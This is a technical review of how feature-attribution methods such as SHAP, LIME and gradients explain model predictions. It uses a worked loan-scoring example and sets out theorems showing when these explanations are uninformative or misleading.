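With three features, the kernel is 2 ÷ (3 × 1 × 2) = 1/3 for single features and 2 ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 1/3 for pairs, so these six coalitions count equally. In the loan example, the Shapley values −7.5, −22.5 and −10 match two of the six changes exactly, those for history and for income with debt. They miss the other four by 2.5 points each, for a total squared error of 25. The fixed-order numbers −5, −25 and −10 match four changes and miss two by 5 points each, for a total of 50. No three numbers that add up to −40 give a total below 25. All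 of the error comes from the joint effect of income and debt, which a sum of separate shares cannot express.

With more features, the kernel gives the most weight to the smallest and largest coalitions. Among ten features, a coalition of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. LIME's weights instead fall steadily as more features are removed. Lundberg and Lee note that LIME's weights were chosen by rule of thumb and do not, in general, produce the Shapley values.

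The number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, from 1,024 for ten features to over a billion for thirty, so KernelSHAP usually runs on a sample of them. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, it needed fewer runs of the model than an older method that sampled the averaging formula directly. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared the public SHAP software with exact Shapley values for classifiers trained on six small data sets. The software ranked every pair of features correctly for only 113 of 3,200 inputs. Near-ties may explain some of the errors, but users could not rely on the software's ranking for these models, even as an estimate of the exact ranking.

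### Shares and slopes

KernelSHAP is a best linear fit in the features' on/off switches, but it has no perturbation radius that can be shrunk. Switching a feature off replaces the applicant's value with reference values, however far away they are, so an income of $40,000 may become $400,000. SHAP is local only in that it explains one prediction at a time, and its values do not approach the gradient as the sample of coalitions grows.

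The difference appears even in a linear model with independent features. There the SHAP value of feature j, whose weight is aⱼ, is the contribution defined earlier:

aⱼ × (xⱼ − mean of xⱼ)

Adding the feature to any coalition changes the expected output by this amount, so the order in which features are added does not matter. The value is zero for a feature at its mean, however steep the slope. An applicant with a credit history of average length gets a value of zero for it, whether each year adds 2 points or 200.

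The same reasoning covers any *additive* model, which is a sum of curves, one for each feature: g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d). If missing features are filled in without regard to the known ones, the SHAP value of feature j is gⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of gⱼ. Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg reported in 2023 that SHAP recovers each component of such a model up to a constant. An analyst can plot a feature's SHAP values for many applicants and read the curve off the plot, including its slope at any point. For these models, the two views of an explanation carry the same information if the analyst has many explanations rather than one.

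This link does not hold when features are multiplied. Suppose f = x₁x₂ is explained at (1, 1), and the features are independent and average zero. The expected output is 0 until both features are known, because any unknown feature averages zero, and then it is 1. Whichever feature is revealed second gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a SHAP value of ½, while the gradient is (1, 1).

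| Input | Output | Gradient | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | ½ and ½ |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | (0.1, 10) | ½ and ½ |
| (0, 5) | 0 | (5, 0) | 0 and 0 |

In the second row, a small change to x₂ has a hundred times the effect of an equal change to x₁, but the two features have the same SHAP value. Kumar and colleagues show that when a model multiplies any number of independent features that average zero, each feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its own value. They conclude that SHAP is as uninformative here about which changes would move the prediction most as an equal split would be for a linear model. But the equal split is easy to defend as a division of credit, because the product is zero if either factor is zero.

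### The question a fair division answers

Kumar and colleagues then ask whether anyone needs the credit to be divided. They consider three reasons for wanting an explanation, taken from earlier work by the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas. People may feel entitled to an explanation as a matter of respect, want to know how to get a different result, or want to judge whether the model's rules are acceptable.

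Research in the social sciences suggests that people explain an event by contrasting it with another that did not happen. SHAP contrasts a prediction with the average prediction, which may be an output that no real input produces. If a model outputs 1 for the 30% of applicants it approves and 0 for the rest, the average is 0.3, but no applicant receives that score and few would ask why they did not.

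People are also selective about causes. Suppose a beetle grows long wings only if it is warm and has at least one of two mutations, and a particular beetle has both. Kumar and colleagues argue that people would name the temperature as the cause, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. If the baseline is a cold beetle with neither mutation, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. These values also rank the temperature first, so the example is a stronger objection to the assumption that every factor should get a share than to the ranking.

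The same arithmetic causes trouble when two columns of data hold the same information. If the product model gains a third feature that always equals x₂, and SHAP fills in missing features to agree with the known ones, the shares at (1, 1) change from ½ each to 2/3 for x₁ and 1/6 for each of the other two. The share of x₁ rises by a third although no prediction has changed. An auditor checking the influence of a protected characteristic could therefore get a different answer depending on whether a perfect proxy for it counts as a separate feature.

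SHAP is least useful as a guide to action. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with a single feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, so a person with x = 1, who gets an output of 2, has a SHAP value of +2. That person might infer that increasing x would raise the output, but 2 is the maximum, and any change in x would lower it.

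The problem remains even with a sensible comparison. In the loan example, debt's share is −22.5, but an applicant who cut the debt to the borrower's $10,000 would gain 25 points. The size of the share is the average of 25 and 20, and the 20 applies to somebody with the borrower's income. The applicant needs only the 25-point effect.

Kumar and colleagues list questions a data scientist might ask when judging a model, such as whether a feature contains processing errors or whether the model relies on accidental correlations. They accept that SHAP values may prompt someone to investigate these questions but doubt that the values settle any of them. This seems fair, though it would apply to almost any list with one number per feature. SHAP values measure how much each fact about an input moves the expected prediction from its starting point, averaged over the orders in which the facts could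 be learned. This is close to what a lender must work out when it compares a refused applicant with the average one.

### Irrelevant features with high scores

Joao Marques-Silva and his colleagues argue, more basically, that exact Shapley values can rank features wrongly. They judge features by a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is *sufficient* if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. Otherwise it is irrelevant.

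In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) give an example with four on-off features, which we can picture as an alarm. It sounds when its mute switch is off and exactly one of its three sensors detects motion. Currently, the mute switch is off, no sensor detects motion, and the alarm is silent. As long as the sensors detect nothing, the alarm stays silent whether the switch is on or off, so the switch is irrelevant. All three sensors are relevant, since any one of them could trigger the alarm.

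To compute the Shapley values, we treat all 16 combinations as equally likely. The alarm sounds in 3 of them, and the mute switch is off in all three, so learning that it is off doubles the chance of an alarm from 3/16 to 3/8. The table shows how much learning each fact changes that chance on average, depending on when we learn it.

| Position in the order | Mute switch is off | A given sensor is quiet |
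|---|---|---|
| First | +0.188 | +0.063 |
| Second | +0.250 | +0.042 |
| Third | +0.250 | −0.083 |
| Last | 0 | −0.500 |
| Shapley value | +0.172 | −0.120 |

The irrelevant switch has the largest score in absolute terms. The last position measures each feature's effect given the present values of all the others, and the switch has no effect there. The other three positions measure the switch's effect when some of the sensors are unknown, and the Shapley value weights all four positions equally.

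The positive score correctly indicates that the switch favours an alarm, which could be used to defend the ranking. Marques-Silva and Huang answer that the switch neither keeps the alarm silent nor could set it off. They also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four on-off features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input, and in 12% this happened when both scores had the same sign.

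These percentages overstate how common the problem is, because they count a function if even one of its 16 inputs shows it. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one on about 10% of individual inputs, and had the largest score, as in the alarm, on about one in 630. Most of these functions also look nothing like a trained model. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such reversals exist for any number of on-off features, but does not show how often they occur in practice.

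The group has since built examples with other kinds of output. One model has two on-off features and outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs −½ if x₂ = 0 and 3/2 if x₂ = 1. At (1, 1), the first feature alone guarantees the output, but its SHAP value is 0 and the second feature's is ¼. Learning x₁ first raises the expected output from ¾ to 1, while learning it second lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1, and the two changes cancel. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a continuous version, which is less convincing because the second feature is irrelevant only when the first equals exactly 1.

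One defence of Shapley values is that they measure something other than relevance. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies by quoting an early paper on Shapley explanations, from 2010, which said that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" would get zero. But the dummy axiom guarantees zero only for a feature that never changes the expected output, whatever else is known, so it does not cover the mute switch. The critics use "no influence" differently, to mean that a feature makes no difference once the other facts of the case are fixed. Their criticism therefore does not refute the axiom, but it does apply to anyone who reads a high SHAP value as a reason for the decision.

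### Changing the value function

The critics later concluded that the Shapley value itself was not the problem. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, keep the averaging formula but replace the expected output with a simpler value function, which assigns a coalition 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. The resulting scores are zero for irrelevant features and positive for all others. In the alarm example, each sensor gets 1/3 and the mute switch gets 0. *The Explanation Game* (2025) takes the same position and recommends abandoning the existing scores where rigour is essential. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a study of database queries, also looks for the remedy in other measures derived from the Shapley value.

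The corrected scores are harder to compute. For some classes of logical circuits, a computer can find ordinary SHAP values quickly, but finding the corrected ones is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. Létoffé and colleagues therefore also tried a change that is easier to compute, running the ordinary SHAP software on a function that records only whether the prediction stays the same. On six small decision trees with more than two possible outputs, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and the modified version never did. This change cannot help with the alarm, because the alarm has only two outputs. The new function is therefore the old one with 0 and 1 exchanged, and the scores only change sign.

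For larger models, the 2026 overview describes a program called nuSHAP, which estimates the corrected scores by sampling orders and tests sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on 11 data sets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and emphasises the top few features. They report "essentially no correlation", but the average overlap ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small data set about iris flowers. Some of the higher figures come from data with very few features, where two rankings overlap more by chance. The comparison shows that the choice of value function often changes the ranking, but not which ranking serves users better, because it takes the corrected scores as the standard.

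The corrected scores also discard information that an applicant might want. Suppose the only possible inputs are mixtures of the applicant's record and the borrower's, and the lender still requires 70 points. Replacing any one of the applicant's three values with the borrower's raises the score to at least 70, so the refusal depends on all three and each gets a corrected score of 1/3. An applicant learns from this that improving any one value enough would reverse the decision, which the ordinary shares of −7.5, −22.5 and −10 do not show. But only the ordinary shares show that debt accounts for more than half of the 40-point gap.

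## The view that these explanations say little about a complex model

A refused applicant may conclude from an attribution that a higher income would raise the score, and an auditor may conclude that the score does not depend on a feature the lender should ignore. Sceptics think that such conclusions are often unfounded when the model is complex, even if the software computes the attribution exactly. Their best evidence is two sets of theorems, one about methods like SHAP, whose numbers add up to the prediction, and one that covers both these methods and gradients.

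### Methods whose numbers add up

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues study attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions always add up to the prediction minus the model's average output over the reference data, as the efficiency axiom requires. It is *linear* if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, it gives each feature the attribution it would give if that feature's function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The method of copying the features in one fixed order also has them, so the results that follow do not depend on the Shapley value's averaging over orders.

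Suppose a model's output either rises or falls when one feature increases by a limited amount and the others stay fixed, and a user has to decide which from the attribution alone. We can judge any rule for deciding by two success rates, its lowest chance of being right on a model whose output rises and its lowest chance on a model whose output falls. A coin toss scores ½ and ½, and always answering "rises" scores 1 and 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a complete and linear method, the two rates never add up to more than 1, so no rule has a better guarantee than guessing.

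The theorem assumes that some of the reference data lie outside the range of changes the user asks about. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way inside that range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can represent such functions.

### Two models with the same attribution

Suppose income is the only feature, the applicant earns $40,000, and the reference data consist of two people, one earning $30,000 and the other $50,000. The table gives the scores from two models, with each model's score changing linearly between the listed incomes.

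| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 50 | 90 |
| $35,000 | 55 | 65 |
| $40,000 | 60 | 60 |
| $45,000 | 65 | 55 |
| $50,000 | 90 | 50 |

Both models give the applicant 60 points and the two reference people an average of 70. Any complete method must therefore give income an attribution of −10 in both. But a $5,000 raise would add 5 points under model A and subtract 5 points under model B.

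The attribution can also change when the model's output for incomes between $35,000 and $45,000 does not. If model A gave 70 points instead of 90 at $50,000, the reference average would fall to 60 and the attribution would become 0.

The general proof uses the same construction for any behaviour near the input and any attribution. It builds a model in which only one feature matters, so that the feature's attribution is the prediction minus the average output. It then changes the model's slope outside the neighbourhood until the average gives that attribution. A model that rises near the input and one that falls can therefore have the same attribution. A rule that answers "rises" with probability p for that attribution is right with probability p on the rising model and 1 − p on the falling one, and these add up to 1. This failure occurs in the neighbourhood the user asked about, whereas the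 no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues only guarantees a failure in some other neighbourhood.

A defender of SHAP could fairly reply that it is meant to measure contributions, not slopes, and the theorem is in large part a rigorous version of that distinction. But people do use SHAP to predict the effects of changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu and colleagues, who concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. The theorem does not strictly cover that case, because it assumes features that can take more than a few values, and a trial either applies a criterion or does not. The inference can still fail for on-off features. In the two-feature model from the previous section, the first feature has a SHAP value of 0 at (1, 1), although switching it off would change the output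 from 1 to 3/2.

### How often the sign misleads

The success rates in the theorem are worst cases, so a single pair of models can give a rule a low rate. To see whether the problem is common, Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often the sign of the attribution at x = 1 differs from the sign of the slope there for the functions f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. For reference data with a certain spread, the signs disagree between a quarter and half of the time.

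For example, let n = 2 and let the reference values average 0, with an average square of 0.6. The attribution is then 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. They have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens for 30% of the functions. Someone who ignored the attribution and always guessed that the slope was negative would be wrong for 31%, so the attribution's sign is almost useless here for predicting the slope's sign. But someone who knew that the model had this form could use the attribution's value to solve for a and get the exact slope, so what people can learn from an attribution depends on what they already know about the model.

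### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because trained models might be easier to explain than the ones in the proof. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular data sets, including credit approvals and the ages of shellfish, and three image data sets. For 20 test inputs per data set, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the outputs. This showed whether raising the feature gave a higher output than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They then measured how well each method's attributions predicted these results.

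SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME did much better on some of the tables but failed on others. On the images, every method did about as well as guessing.

The image results are weak evidence against the methods, because each feature was a single pixel and few people need to know what happens when one pixel changes slightly. The results for tabular data matter more. Those networks were trained in the ordinary way, so SHAP can fail even on models that were not designed to make it fail. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned fairly simple functions, for which a gradient predicts the effect of moderate changes well.

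### Querying the model directly

Anyone who can run the model can avoid the problem by trying the changes. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse this for models that are *Lipschitz* with constant L, meaning that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing p features by up to δ can raise the output by at least ε. The auditor tries n random changes and reports an effect if any of them raises the output. This never gives a false alarm, and the chance of detecting a real effect is given as

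1 − (1 − (2ε ÷ Lδ)ᵖ)ⁿ

One example is a watermark that covers ten pixels. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, about 20,000 runs give a 90% chance of detection. The same formula gives 5 runs for one feature and about 210 million for twenty.

The formula underestimates the number of runs needed, because it assumes that the affected region extends to both sides of the point with the largest effect. If that point is at a corner of the range, the region is only half as wide for each feature, and ten features need about 22 million runs, so blind search is practical only for a few features at a time. But people often have a specific change in mind, and testing it takes a single run. For example, an applicant who expects a raise to $45,000 can ask the lender to score that income.

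### Which methods the theorem leaves out

The theorem does not apply to gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME, because they are not complete. It also does not cover the version of SHAP that fills in missing features with values consistent with the known ones. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for that version but have not proved it.

They state that a gradient always shows whether a model is sensitive to a feature, as long as the changes are small enough. This is true of any single model, but how small the changes must be depends on the model. The functions 0 and 1000x² both have a gradient of zero at x = 0, yet at x = 0.1 the second has risen to 10. For any distance the user chooses, a large enough multiplier of x² gives a function that has a zero gradient at x = 0 but rises steeply within that distance. Their proposition uses one distance for a whole class of models, so it is false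 for a class that includes all such functions, and gradients too are subject to an impossibility theorem.

### The definition of an informative explanation

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) define in four steps what it means to learn something from an explanation beyond what the prediction already revealed.

1. Start with the class of functions that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees. This class represents the user's background knowledge.
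2. Show the user the prediction at x₀, and keep only the functions that give the same output there.
3. Show the user the explanation, and keep only the functions that would also receive the same explanation.
4. Draw a random sample of other inputs. List every combination of outputs that the functions from step 2 can produce on the sample, and do the same for the functions from step 3.

The explanation is *informative* if the second list has a positive probability of missing something from the first. A method is informative for a class of functions if this condition holds for every function in the class and almost every input, once the sample is large enough. The method is *fully uninformative* if the condition almost never holds, whatever the sample size.

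An explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly accurate but uninformative, since step 3 removes nothing. The gradient of a decision tree is zero at almost every input, so the user learns only that the tree does not split exactly at x₀. This eliminates the trees that do split there, but for each of them there is another tree that splits slightly to one side and gives the same outputs on the sample. Background knowledge can also make an explanation redundant, as when a gradient shows that every feature has a slope of 1 and the user already knew this.

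### Why tiny wiggles make a gradient useless

Suppose the user knows that the score is a linear function of income and that it equals 60 at $40,000. Many lines pass through that point. Once the user learns that the gradient is 1.25, only one line remains, and it gives the score at every income.

Now suppose the user knows only that the score stays within 0.01 points of some straight line. One possibility is

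60 − 3(x − 40) + 0.01 × sin(425(x − 40))

where x is income in thousands of dollars. At x = 40, the line has a slope of −3 and the wiggle has a slope of 0.01 × 425 = 4.25, so the gradient is again 1.25. Yet each additional thousand dollars of income lowers the score by about 3 points. The same trick works for a line of any slope.

To prove that the gradient is fully uninformative for such functions, Günther and colleagues take any function that gives the right prediction at x₀, and any random sample. The sampled inputs almost certainly all lie at some distance from x₀. They bend the function only within that distance, so that it has the reported gradient at x₀. The new function fits the explanation and gives the same outputs on the sample as the original, so the explanation rules out no combination of outputs.

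Their Theorem 5.2 extends this result to all differentiable functions, all polynomials, and all functions with continuous gradients below a fixed limit. A limit on the slope does not help because the slope can still change abruptly. The wiggly function above is never steeper than 7.25 points per thousand dollars, so a limit of 10 would not exclude it.

The second half of the theorem gives the remedy. Gradients are informative if the class limits both their size and how fast they change. They are also informative for polynomials with limits on their degree and coefficients, because those limits restrict how fast the gradient can change. If the gradient changes by at most β times the distance between two inputs, then

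|f(y) − f(x₀) − ∇f(x₀)·(y − x₀)| ≤ (β/2) × ‖y − x₀‖²

where ∇f(x₀) is the gradient and ‖y − x₀‖ is the distance from x₀ to y. For the original loan formula, with the applicant's debt and history held fixed, β is less than 0.15 for incomes above $30,000. Given the gradient of 1.25 and this limit, the score at $45,000 must be between 64.4 and 68.1. It is actually 65.6. For the wiggly function β is about 1,806, and the same calculation gives a range of more than 45,000 points.

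### SHAP and deep trees

Günther and colleagues' Theorem 6.2 shows that SHAP is fully uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. This holds even though SHAP uses the model's outputs far from the explained input, which might seem to make it harder to defeat with local changes. They use the common version of SHAP, which fills in missing features without regard to the known ones.

The SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the model's overall average and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. If the features are continuous, a random sample almost certainly contains no such inputs. A deep enough tree can therefore have any output in a tiny box around each sampled input while keeping the original model's outputs on inputs that share a value with x₀. This changes the overall average, but adjusting the tree's output in some other region can restore it. The tree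 then has the original SHAP values at x₀ and arbitrary outputs on the sample.

A tree of depth at most K has at most 2ᴷ end points, called leaves, each of which gives one output. A suitable sample can include a point from every leaf, so there is no other region where the output could be changed to correct the average. Since the SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average, they determine the average once the prediction is known. This rules out some combinations of outputs that were possible before the explanation, so SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth.

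This makes SHAP informative only in a weak sense. A tree with 30 levels can have over a billion leaves, and the proof needs a sample large enough to use them all. The definition requires only that the explanation rule something out, and a user might never notice the difference. Günther and colleagues say informativeness is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, and they leave the question of how much information an explanation carries to future work.

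SHAP is also fully uninformative for sums of single-feature curves if each curve can be an arbitrarily deep tree. This is compatible with the earlier result that an analyst can recover such curves by plotting the SHAP values of many applicants. The plotted values are correct, but joining them assumes that the curve does nothing unexpected in between. The theorems do not make that assumption, and Günther and colleagues prove that any finite number of explanations remains uninformative without it.

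### Data on a diagonal

SHAP can also fail for very simple functions if some combinations of feature values never occur. Suppose two features are both low for half of the people and both high for the other half. Three models give the same predictions for everyone but differ on the combinations that never occur. The last column shows the SHAP values for a person with both features high.

| Model | Low, low | High, high | High, low | Low, high | SHAP values |
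|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the first column | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 and 0 |
| Follows the second column | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Returns 0 when they differ | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ and ½ |

SHAP replaces one column at a time, so its values depend on the model's outputs for people who do not exist. Günther and colleagues study grid functions, which are constant on each cell of a grid. They prove that SHAP is fully uninformative for grid functions that average zero when all the data lie on a diagonal of the grid. If the data can fall in every cell, SHAP is informative for grid functions.

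Here, "informative" means informative about realistic inputs. The SHAP values in the table do differ between a model that uses the first column and one that uses the second. An engineer who plans to drop one of the columns would want to know which one the model uses, even though the choice has never affected a prediction.

### Trained models and exploratory use

The most direct objection to these theorems is that they cover every function a class of models could contain, while a user has one trained model. Lenders don't train models to oscillate 425 times as fast as an ordinary sine wave around one applicant. A user who considers such functions unlikely can reasonably treat a gradient of 1.25 as evidence that a raise would help. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework rules out functions only when it can do so with certainty, and they suggest extending it to conclusions that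 hold with high probability.

The experiments on tabular data partly support this reply, since gradients often predicted the effects of moderate changes in trained networks. They don't support it for SHAP, and they also show that a user can't tell in advance whether a given network's gradients will predict these effects. That uncertainty is a serious problem for someone contesting a refusal, but less so for an engineer with thousands of predictions to examine.

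Günther and colleagues still accept local explanations as rules of thumb for exploring data and for debugging, where an occasional false lead does little harm. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) makes a similar case for science, using examples from biomedical research in which imperfect explanations of models suggested new hypotheses. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) also defends such explanations, while acknowledging that pessimism about them is now common in medicine and elsewhere. The case for using them in science is convincing as long as somebody tests the hypotheses by other means. For instance, researchers could check Liu and colleagues' claim about the cancer trials by removing a criterion and recalculating the survival measure.

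### What a guarantee would have to show

A user who does not know that a model is smooth can still learn from a gradient if it comes with a guarantee. Günther and colleagues propose reporting the gradient at x₀ along with a radius r and a limit β on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. They prove that this combination is informative even for the class of functions restricted only by a limit on their slopes, where the gradient alone is uninformative.

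The guarantee has to cover every input within the radius, because the function could wiggle between any finite set of test points. It also has to be tight enough for the decision. By the inequality above, a positive slope s guarantees a higher output only for increases smaller than 2s/β. With the loan formula's slope of 1.25 and a β of 0.15, the applicant can rely on the direction of the effect for raises of up to about $16,700, but with the wiggly function's β, the limit is $1.38.

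Most existing certificates limit how much a model's output can change when its input changes. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of work on neural networks with such a limit. The limit protects predictions against small changes to the input, but Theorem 5.2 shows that limiting the slope is not enough to make gradients informative. Létoffé and colleagues also describe models with such a limit whose SHAP values are still misleading, and Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem holds for models with such a limit too.

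*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) instead certifies the explanation itself, pixel by pixel, against small changes to an image. This stability protects users from explanations that change for no good reason, but it need not reveal anything about the model, since an explanation that did not depend on the model at all would be perfectly stable. The gradient, by contrast, is determined by the model's outputs, so limiting how much it can change also limits what the model can do.

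The closest match is *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), which calculates limits on how fast a network's gradient changes. It uses them to certify that small changes to an input cannot alter the predicted class, but the inequality above needs the same kind of limit. The paper's limits are centred on one input, which can make them much tighter than limits that hold everywhere. In its example, the S-shaped function tanh has a slope of 1 at its steepest, but a straight line from the curve's point at x = 2 to any other point on it has a slope below 0.582.

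These limits are hard to obtain for many models. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) notes that even the simpler limit on output changes is often infeasible to compute, and that certificates based on a limit for the whole model tend to be too cautious for individual inputs. It instead uses random samples to estimate how often a prediction stays the same after small changes to an explanation's set of features, which gives a statistical guarantee rather than a certain one. Many neural networks also consist of flat pieces joined at creases, where the gradient jumps, so no β holds across a crease. Within one piece, the gradient describes the model exactly, and a useful guarantee could state the distance to the nearest crease.

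Developers could also train models to be smoother. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) analyses a model that applies a curved function to a weighted sum of the features, and finds that its gradients are more stable when the function bends less and the weights are smaller. The paper therefore recommends changing how models are trained instead of designing new explanation methods.

Ulrike von Luxburg, one of Günther's co-authors, is scheduled to give an invited talk at NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, in Paris on 9 December. She will discuss what the theorems mean for the European Union's AI Act. According to the abstract, the results cast doubt on using such explanations for complex models in a legal context, and she will propose accompanying each explanation with "concrete, valid interpretations".

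### Models that are simple from the start

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can understand instead of relying on explanations of complex ones. Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, a user can't tell whether a given case is in the other 10%.

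This argument is strongest against a surrogate meant to describe the whole model, since a local explanation is not meant to replace the model. But Rudin also points out that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, and concluded from the linear model's weights that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race, since age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

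Rudin also disputes that readable models are less accurate. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, predicts new arrests about equally well. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%, and the team gained more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. Both examples use tables with meaningful features, and most lending data has this form. Rudin accepts that complex networks have a large advantage in recognising images, though she thinks developers can make parts of them interpretable without losing accuracy.

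Günther and colleagues prove that explanations become informative only when the model is simple in a mathematical sense, whereas Rudin wants models simple enough for a person to read. A shallow decision tree is simple in both senses, so SHAP is informative about it, but a person can read the tree without SHAP. A neural network with millions of parameters and a small β is simple only in the mathematical sense. Even when a model has a short formula, giving each feature its own weight may not work. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that such weights fail for some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that weights for whole groups of features can succeed. Günther and colleagues' theorems give a lender an alternative to Rudin's proposal. If the lender can prove that β is small around an applicant, it can keep a model that nobody can read and still give the applicant a gradient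 worth acting on.

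## Does LIME compute the best linear fit?

By default, LIME converts every feature into an on/off indicator and uses weighted least squares to fit a linear function of these indicators rather than of the model's own features. Most of the altered copies of the input that it generates lie far from the original. Its coefficients are therefore differences between average outputs, not slopes, and they do not approach the gradient as the kernel width shrinks.

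### How LIME explains a row of a table

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the public LIME software by default handles numerical data, such as loan records.

1. For each feature, divide the training data into four bins, with a quarter of the records in each.
2. Make 5,000 altered copies of the input. For each feature of each copy, pick one of the four bins at random and draw a value from a bell curve truncated at the edges of that bin.
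3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Replace each value in a copy with an indicator, which is 1 if the value is in the same bin as the applicant's and 0 otherwise.
5. Give each copy the weight exp(−m ÷ 2ν²), where m is the number of indicators that are 0 and ν is the *kernel width*.
6. Fit a linear function of the indicators to the outputs by *ridge regression*, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.

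According to its documentation, LIME limits each explanation to ten features by default. A line of an explanation might read "income between $35,000 and $55,000: −10".

Published accounts give different default kernel widths for LIME. The code, which Snyk's *How to use lime* reproduces, sets the width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, and a comment in the copy at Hugging Face's *lime tabular* gives the same rule. Garreau and von Luxburg put the 0.75 inside the square root, and Gaudel and colleagues give the width as 0.75. For ten features, the three versions give widths of 2.37, 2.74 and 0.75.

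With the width set in the code, a copy that shares none of the applicant's bins still has a weight of exp(−1 ÷ 1.125) = 0.41, compared with 1 for a copy that shares all of them, regardless of the number of features. With three features, 42% of the copies share none of the applicant's bins and fewer than 2% share all three, so the fit mostly reflects applicants who are very different from the one being explained.

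### What happens to a linear model

A linear model makes a good test, because its slopes are known and are the same everywhere. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out the coefficients that LIME gives such a model when the number of copies is large. They used a modified version, in which the data follow a bell curve, the weights depend on a copy's actual distance from the input, and the regression has no penalty. Their formula for feature j can be rearranged as

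βⱼ = aⱼ × (average of xⱼ inside the input's bin − average of xⱼ outside it)

where aⱼ is the model's slope and both averages use the kernel's weights. The coefficient is proportional to the slope, and a feature that the model ignores gets zero. But the multiplier in brackets depends on the bins, the kernel width and the input, and it differs from feature to feature.

In Garreau and von Luxburg's main example, the model is f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, and eight more features have no effect. With 10,000 copies and a kernel width of 1, LIME gives x₁ a coefficient of about 11.4 and x₂ about −4.1. The signs are right and the other eight coefficients are close to zero. But a reader would think that x₁ mattered almost three times as much as x₂, although their slopes in the model are equally steep. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against relying on the sizes of the coefficients.

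When they reduced the width to 0.53, x₂ disappeared from the explanation while x₁ kept a clearly nonzero coefficient. This happens because multiplying the bell curve of the data by the bell-shaped kernel gives another bell curve, whose centre lies between the average of the data and the explained value. Narrowing the kernel moves the centre towards the explained value. If it reaches the exact middle of the bin, the average inside the bin equals the average outside, and the multiplier is zero. The width at which a feature switches off is given by

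ν² = s² × (x − m) ÷ (m − μ)

where x is the explained value, m is the midpoint of its bin, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the data. Such a width exists only if the explained value and the mean of the data lie on opposite sides of the midpoint.

Suppose the data have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that one of the four bins runs from 0 to 0.674. For an explained value of 0.45 and a slope of 10, the formula gives these coefficients:

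| Kernel width | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 |
| 0.58 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −1.8 |

The model's slope is always positive, but someone who used the narrowest of these kernels would conclude that raising the feature lowers the output.

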